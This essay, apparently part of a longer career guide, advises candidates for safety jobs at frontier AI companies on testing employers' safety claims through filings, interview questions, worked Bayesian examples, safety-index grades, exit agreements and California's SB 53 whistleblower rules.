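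METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models hadn't, and METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. So the main complaint is about what Anthropic told the public. METR (2026) had already criticised this part of Anthropic's reporting in May, when it found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small survey of staff.

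Anthropic's position then changed within days, as Zinner shows by comparing three versions of the filing for its stock-market listing. In the first, dated 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November. Most of the team judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before October 2025, and the team guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the increase. The next day Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. On 10 November Anthropic announced in a further amendment that it had met the threshold.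 It based this on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on current models.

The answers to the five questions are mixed here. Anthropic declared the threshold itself, in a document for investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement on its news or policy pages. But it based the declaration on expectations, as a cautious company should when its measurements lag behind its research. It also gave METR far more data than evaluators usually get. However, outsiders can't check the forecasts behind the decision, because Anthropic redacted them. Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details could help other companies go faster.

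It is less clear what changed as a result. Anthropic's policy for this stage includes recording all critical AI development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. It also includes ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether models are aligned. On 10 November the company said only that it was still evaluating the implications. Three weeks later Amodei announced the 14-day rule and revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said the delay was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, that no security incident had caused it, and that the company would extend it if necessary. Six weeks is a long time when competitors are only a few months apart, but it isn't clear that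 Anthropic delayed because it had met the threshold.

A candidate for a safety job at Anthropic could therefore ask:

- "What did your team do differently in the week after 10 November?"
- "Did anyone argue for declaring the threshold in August, and who disagreed?"
- "Which parts of the new monitoring are running, and do they cover senior researchers?"
- "Who decides whether a model advances the frontier, and who can allow an exception during the 14 days?"
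- "What has to be finished before pretraining starts, and who can say that it isn't?"

Anthropic is now a listed company, so its staff may have legal as well as commercial reasons not to discuss forecasts. They should still be able to explain who makes these decisions. The threshold is supposed to change how the company works, so it matters if a member of the safety team has noticed no change since the declaration.

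### Uses the company refuses

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best-known recent case of an AI company refusing to allow certain uses of its model. The company sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to an October report by The Next Web. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted in November.

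Anthropic lost government contracts over this, so the refusal is better evidence than a statement of values, though how much better depends on what it cost overall. Axios' *Scoop* says it isn't clear that the choice reduced Anthropic's revenue on balance, since the Claude app reached first place in the US app charts after the dispute. It is also unclear whether the delay to pretraining cost the company money overall, because its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and at other times is forced to act by circumstances. None of this makes the refusal insincere. Anthropic took a real risk before it could know how the public would react, and that is probably better evidence about its leaders than the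 final effect on revenue.

Candidates should check exactly what a company has refused, because an assurance about mass surveillance of Americans doesn't protect anyone else, and one about autonomous weapons leaves many other military uses open. Useful questions for any company are *"Which customer or contract did you last turn down because of how they would use the model?"*, *"Does the rule also bind partners who resell it?"* and *"Who could make an exception for a government?"* If the person answering can only point to the published usage policy, candidates can ask how the company finds out that a customer has broken it, since a company that can't see how a customer uses its model has little chance of enforcing a refusal.

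### Writing a personal red line

Ben Todd's advice to write down commitments in advance works only if the condition is something the employee will notice. "I'll leave if the company becomes reckless" fails because someone who has slowly got used to recklessness won't think the company has become reckless. A better commitment names an event, a date or number, and what the employee will do. Two friends who know the facts should be able to agree on whether the event has happened.

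| Vague | Observable |
|---|---|
| "I'll object if safety research doesn't get enough support." | "If my team gets less than half the compute in our agreed plan for two quarters running, I'll raise it with the head of research in writing." |
| "I'll leave if they abandon their safety policy." | "If the company releases a model without a safeguard that the framework required on the day I joined, and doesn't fix this within a month of my objection, I'll resign." |
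| "I won't do capabilities work." | "If I spend more than a third of my time on it for three months, I'll ask to move back. If I'm still doing it three months later, I'll leave." |

The second line refers to the framework as it stood on the day the employee joined, because the company can rewrite it later. The employee should keep a copy of that version. The third addresses a warning from 80,000 Hours that a job can change until it no longer has the effect the person hoped to have by taking it.

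It also matters which events a person chooses. In the first section's example of safety research, joining made sense if *p*, the probability that the company acts on safety concerns when doing so is expensive, was above 44%. Suppose a candidate starts at 60% and thinks a two-quarter compute shortfall has a 10% chance of happening at a company that acts on such concerns and a 50% chance at one that doesn't. If it happens, Bayes' rule gives

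*p* = (0.6 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 23%

which is well below 44%, so leaving would be reasonable. A rushed launch might have an 80% chance at the first kind of company and 90% at the second. In that case *p* falls only to about 57%, and resigning over it would be an overreaction. The numbers are invented, but they show why a line should be something that a careful company would rarely do.

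If the company crosses a red line, an employee should usually ask a question or object before resigning. 80,000 Hours thinks that internal complaints and resignations often make no difference to the company and can backfire, so people should leave mainly because they could do more good, or less harm, elsewhere. They also need to be able to afford to leave. 80,000 Hours advises people to keep savings and intellectual influences outside the company.

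Without reading their list to the interviewer, candidates can ask, "Has anyone on this team refused to work on something, and what happened to them?" A good answer describes a real disagreement and a person who still does interesting work there. If nobody has ever refused anything, candidates can ask what the team would do if someone did, and whether a new employee could get that commitment in writing before starting.

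## When to ask, whom to ask and how to check the answers

The company is judging the candidate for most of the hiring process, so a blunt question about safety is riskier in the first interview than after an offer. In advice from its head of recruiting published in July 2025, OpenAI tells applicants that interviews are "a two-way street" and that they shouldn't be afraid to ask about its mission, culture and people. But it also says that alignment with its mission drives the company, and tells applicants to prepare an answer to "Why OpenAI?" An applicant could reasonably worry that asking about broken promises will make them seem poorly aligned with that mission.

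This is riskier for some jobs than for others. Farquhar and Shah want people who believe AGI might come soon and could threaten humanity's existence, so a well-informed safety question probably helps an applicant to their team. It might not help someone applying for a sales job. Either way, the candidate can reduce the risk by asking easy questions first and saving the hard ones for later.

### An order for the questions

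Google DeepMind's safety team has published its hiring stages. Applicants send a CV and a short note, and those who pass the first screening have a brief interview. A fairly small number then have about four remote interviews, and a very small number meet particular teams after that. The process usually takes at least two months. Here is one way to spread the questions across these stages.

| Stage | Whom to ask | What to ask |
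|---|---|---|
| Before applying | Nobody yet | Read the safety framework, the latest risk report and the team's recent papers, and note which claims need checking |
| Screening interview | Recruiter or interviewer | Facts: who leads the team, how big it is, what the later stages test |
| Main interviews | Possible colleagues | One question each, about work the interviewer has done |
| Team matching | Future manager and teammates | The harder questions about launches, lost arguments and compute |
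| After the offer | Non-managers, former staff, human resources | Anything still unanswered, the contract terms and the role's scope |

The reading comes first because it leaves interview time for things that aren't public. Farquhar and Shah ask people to post questions as comments on their hiring post instead of emailing them. A public answer is also more useful than a private one because anyone who knows better can correct it.

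Safety interviews aren't standardised, so it is normal to ask a recruiter what to expect. Yong and Joseph, a machine learning researcher and a programme manager at the nonprofit Constellation, recommend this in a guide for people interviewing for safety jobs. They also suggest using university alumni networks or shared contacts to ask researchers at the organisation for a 15-minute conversation. They think researchers are more likely to agree once the applicant has reached the interview stage. The guide is meant to help people pass interviews, but applicants can also use the conversation to find out what the team is like.

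The candidate should choose the person for at least one of these conversations, because a recruiter will naturally suggest enthusiastic people. Non-managers are useful because they have no vacancy to fill and know what happened to their own requests for compute. Former staff are often easy to find. Farquhar and Shah mention that many people who used to work with their team are now at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute.

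Finally, the candidate should get the role's scope in writing, as some protection against the job changing. 80,000 Hours has heard of people being steered from safety roles into other jobs, and plans can also change for honest reasons. Farquhar and Shah say they hire excellent people and then adapt the team to them, and they expect more change in their newer research areas. A short email is enough: "As I understand it, I'd spend at least two-thirds of my time on control research and report to this person. Is that right?" The reply may not bind the company, but the employee can compare the job with it a year later.

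### Anthropic's culture interview

All Anthropic candidates have a culture interview, which tests their values and fit with the company rather than their technical skill. Axios reported in August 2026 that one applicant remembered being asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a more general question about safety decisions that could reduce revenue. A former employee said the company suggests questions to interviewers but doesn't fully script them. Candidates also have to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it.

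The stock question seems to be newer than the culture interview itself. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has said that the company has had a culture interview "since day one", but two former employees told Axios that it previously did not include this question. Posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, show that candidates were getting the question in 2025. A source also told Axios that Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, which may be why the company asks it.

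The question is weak evidence about Anthropic, because a company that would never sacrifice its share price could ask it just as easily. Turning down strong engineers over their answers would be stronger evidence, because the company would lose people it could use, but a candidate can't see how often that happens. Applicants can also rehearse their answers, and some pay thousands of dollars for coaching.

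One person wrote on Blind that they had honestly told the interviewer they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like this. Answering honestly still seems best, since a candidate who pretends in the interview would have to keep pretending in the job. The candidate can then ask the interviewer, *"When did a safety decision last cost the company money, and how did the people you work with react?"* The interviewer is an employee nominated for the task and may not work on safety, so the candidate should ask what they have seen themselves rather than how the company makes decisions.

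### What people with offers can ask for

An anonymous employee of an AI company argues in *Potential employees have a unique lever* that people with offers can influence the company as well as learn about it. Companies compete hard for good researchers, so they start to care what a candidate thinks once they have made an offer. The employee suggests thanking the recruiter and then naming a change that would make the offer easy to accept, such as a larger alignment team, an independent board or outside audits. Anyone who declines should tell the recruiter why, because recruiters have to explain to their managers why they lost people. If enough candidates give the same reason, the company may act on it.

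The evidence for this is thin. The employee has seen people with offers win concessions and has heard recruiters say that such requests affect strategy, but doesn't describe any specific concession. The main public example is Google, which changed its sexual harassment rules and let a Pentagon contract lapse after protests by thousands of employees, who together have much more power than one candidate. The employee accepts that the method works best when many candidates ask for the same few things and the company badly wants to hire the person asking.

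The argument is even weaker at Anthropic, which doesn't negotiate offers, according to Axios. That rule is mainly about pay, and a candidate could still ask for a bigger safety team. But a company that would rather lose people than adjust their salaries probably won't reorganise itself for one of them. The candidate can then only decline the offer and say why.

Requests for information are easier for the company to grant, and a candidate can make them even when the terms of the offer are fixed. A candidate could ask for half an hour with a junior member of the team, the rules on publishing, or a copy of the documents that staff sign when they leave. The anonymous employee has never heard of a company withdrawing an offer over safety requests, but can't promise that it won't happen. They warn against making such requests before the offer.

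The employee also advises people who accept an offer to praise the company's good safety practices in public. It would be wiser to wait a few months, until they have seen whether the practices are real.

### Why honest people give misleading answers

80,000 Hours expects most employees to be honest about the good their company does, but warns that companies select people who believe in their decisions. For example, suppose 20 of a company's 100 safety staff come to doubt its leaders, and 15 of them leave. Only 5 of the remaining 85 are doubters, so 94% of current staff trust the leadership, compared with 80% of the original group. Former staff are biased in the other direction, and some may still own shares in the company, so it makes sense to talk to both groups.

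Interviewers may not know the answer. An engineer who has never been in a launch meeting may sincerely believe that the safety team can stop a launch. Others know of an example but can't discuss it because it involves an unreleased model or a customer. It helps to ask first, "If there were an example, would you be allowed to tell me about it?"

True answers also go out of date, because people change jobs and companies rewrite their policies. A candidate should ask when each event happened and whether the people involved still have the same jobs.

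Candidates may also trust frankness too much. Psychologists have studied "realistic job previews", in which an employer tells candidates about the bad parts of a job as well as the good. *Umbrella summary* (Graef, 2020) describes four meta-analyses of this research. In field experiments, previews slightly improved retention and made the organisation seem more honest but also less attractive. *Effects of realistic job previews on multiple organizational outcomes* (Phillips, 1998) combined 40 studies that measured outcomes such as dropping out of recruitment, early expectations, job performance and turnover. These outcomes concern what candidates believed and did, not whether the employer kept its word. So the research doesn't show that an employer who admits its faults will behave better, and it gives some reason to think that admitting them earns trust whether or not the employer does. A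 frank answer is useful when it contains a fact the candidate can check.

### How far an answer should move a candidate

Suppose a candidate thinks there is a 50% chance that a safety team has real influence. Bayes' rule gives the new odds after an answer:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this answer if the team has influence ÷ chance if it doesn't)

All the numbers in the table are invented.

| What the candidate hears | Chance if influential | Chance if not | New probability of influence |
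|---|---|---|---|
| General reassurance | 90% | 70% | 56% |
| No reassurance at all | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| A specific case that can be checked | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| No such case | 40% | 90% | 31% |

Reassurance barely changes the estimate because nearly every team offers it. Its absence would be a bad sign but will rarely happen. A team without real influence would find it much harder to give a specific case, so the candidate learns a lot either way. In the first section's example of safety research, joining made sense above 44%. If the team's influence is a fair guide to whether the company acts on safety concerns, this candidate would join after hearing reassurance and decline after hearing that there was no case.

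Hearing no case described is much weaker evidence at a secretive company. If strict confidentiality rules mean that only 20% of influential teams and 5% of the others would describe one, hearing none lowers the estimated chance that the team is influential only to 46%. A candidate may still have other reasons to dislike the secrecy.

Hearing the same story from a second colleague adds little evidence, because once a story is going round a company, people will repeat it whether or not the team has much influence. If a second person would repeat it 80% of the time at an influential team and 75% of the time elsewhere, the estimated chance that the team is influential rises only from 85.7% to 86.5%. A second, unrelated case as strong as the first would raise it to 97%. So the candidate should ask each person for an example from their own work, and ask the second person about the first story only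 to check its details.

### Costly signals, ratings and departures

The big expenditures that 80,000 Hours tells candidates to look for can be costly signals, meaning actions that are expensive for a company that doesn't mean what it says. But companies may also spend heavily for other reasons. For example, a company that cared nothing about catastrophic risk would still spend a lot on security to protect its trade secrets. Letting outside evaluators publish criticism is a better signal, because it does the most damage to a company with something to hide. OpenAI's promise of compute to its superalignment team would have been a costly signal if OpenAI had delivered it, and Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms was one at the time.

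Independent ratings collect some of this evidence. 80,000 Hours recommends one of them, AI Lab Watch. Its founder explained in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* that it began as one person's work, with no funding or affiliation. The scores that 80,000 Hours quotes are from 2024, so readers may want to check when AI Lab Watch was last updated before using it.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded the companies. The institute itself scored the companies' whistleblowing policies.

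| Company | Overall grade | Governance and accountability | Whistleblowing policy (out of 10) | Safety exception to gagging terms (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | 5.7 | 9 |
| OpenAI | C | C | 5.4 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C− | 5.6 | 9 |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | 4.7 | 0 |
| xAI | F | F | 1.0 | 0 |

The reviewers chose their own weights, so small differences between companies don't mean much. The grades also describe whole companies, but a candidate would join one team. The index is more useful as a source of questions. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group, so an applicant could ask whether the leaders have ever used that power. The institute also found that reassuring public messages from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match their commercial conduct and positions on legislation, which is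 another reason not to rely on what leaders say.

Several senior people leaving one safety team within a few months is a warning. The total number of departures is not very informative, because large companies lose people all the time. Outsiders often can't tell why someone left. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI fired an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT, and gave sexual discrimination as the reason. A candidate can't settle a dispute like that, but can ask the team how many people have left in the past year, where they went, and whether it would mind if the candidate spoke to one of them.

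### What people are free to say

Former employees' accounts are only useful if they are free to criticise the company. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which barred them from criticising it. According to 80,000 Hours, people risked losing their equity, and the agreements even barred them from acknowledging that the agreements existed. OpenAI ended the practice after a public outcry. A candidate who had called former employees in 2023 and heard no complaints might have concluded that they had none.

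OpenAI's employees first saw these terms when they left, so reading the offer letter would not have revealed them. A candidate should ask to see the standard exit documents and whether a departing employee who refuses to sign them keeps all the equity they have earned.

Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024. Meta still enforces one. An emergency arbitration ruling bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a memoir about the company, from promoting the book or disparaging Meta, and each breach could cost her $50,000. Google DeepMind can deserve its high mark for its safety exception even if, as Wiblin complains, its contracts forbid staff for life from criticising Google. A contract can allow a safety report to a regulator and still forbid a critical blog post. The mark depends partly on what Google told the institute, because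 Google's full whistleblowing policy isn't public.

California's SB 53 protects some employees who raise concerns. According to the text CounselStack reproduces, a frontier developer can't use a contract or policy to stop a "covered employee" from reporting to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's rules for frontier developers.

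The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains the limits of the law's protections. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, who might be a few specialists or a large share of the staff. Other employees have protection only when they report a violation of the law. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Contractors have no protection. The law applies only to employment contracts governed by California law, so a Google DeepMind researcher employed in London would have to rely on British law.

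Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that they must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly summaries to officers and directors. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that the summaries exclude any officer or director whom the report accuses. The state can fine a company only up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. A lawsuit is a bigger threat, because an employee who wins can get damages and, under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, attorney's fees.

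The law protects employees who report concerns to the authorities or inside the company, but not those who speak to a journalist or tell a candidate that the safety team keeps losing arguments. What candidates can learn therefore still depends on what employees' contracts allow them to say.

In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only OpenAI as publicly known to meet both the compute and revenue thresholds for a large frontier developer. Candidates at other companies should therefore ask human resources whether the company considers itself covered and whether their job would make them a covered employee. Employers must give new hires notice of their rights under the law, so candidates can ask to read it before signing.
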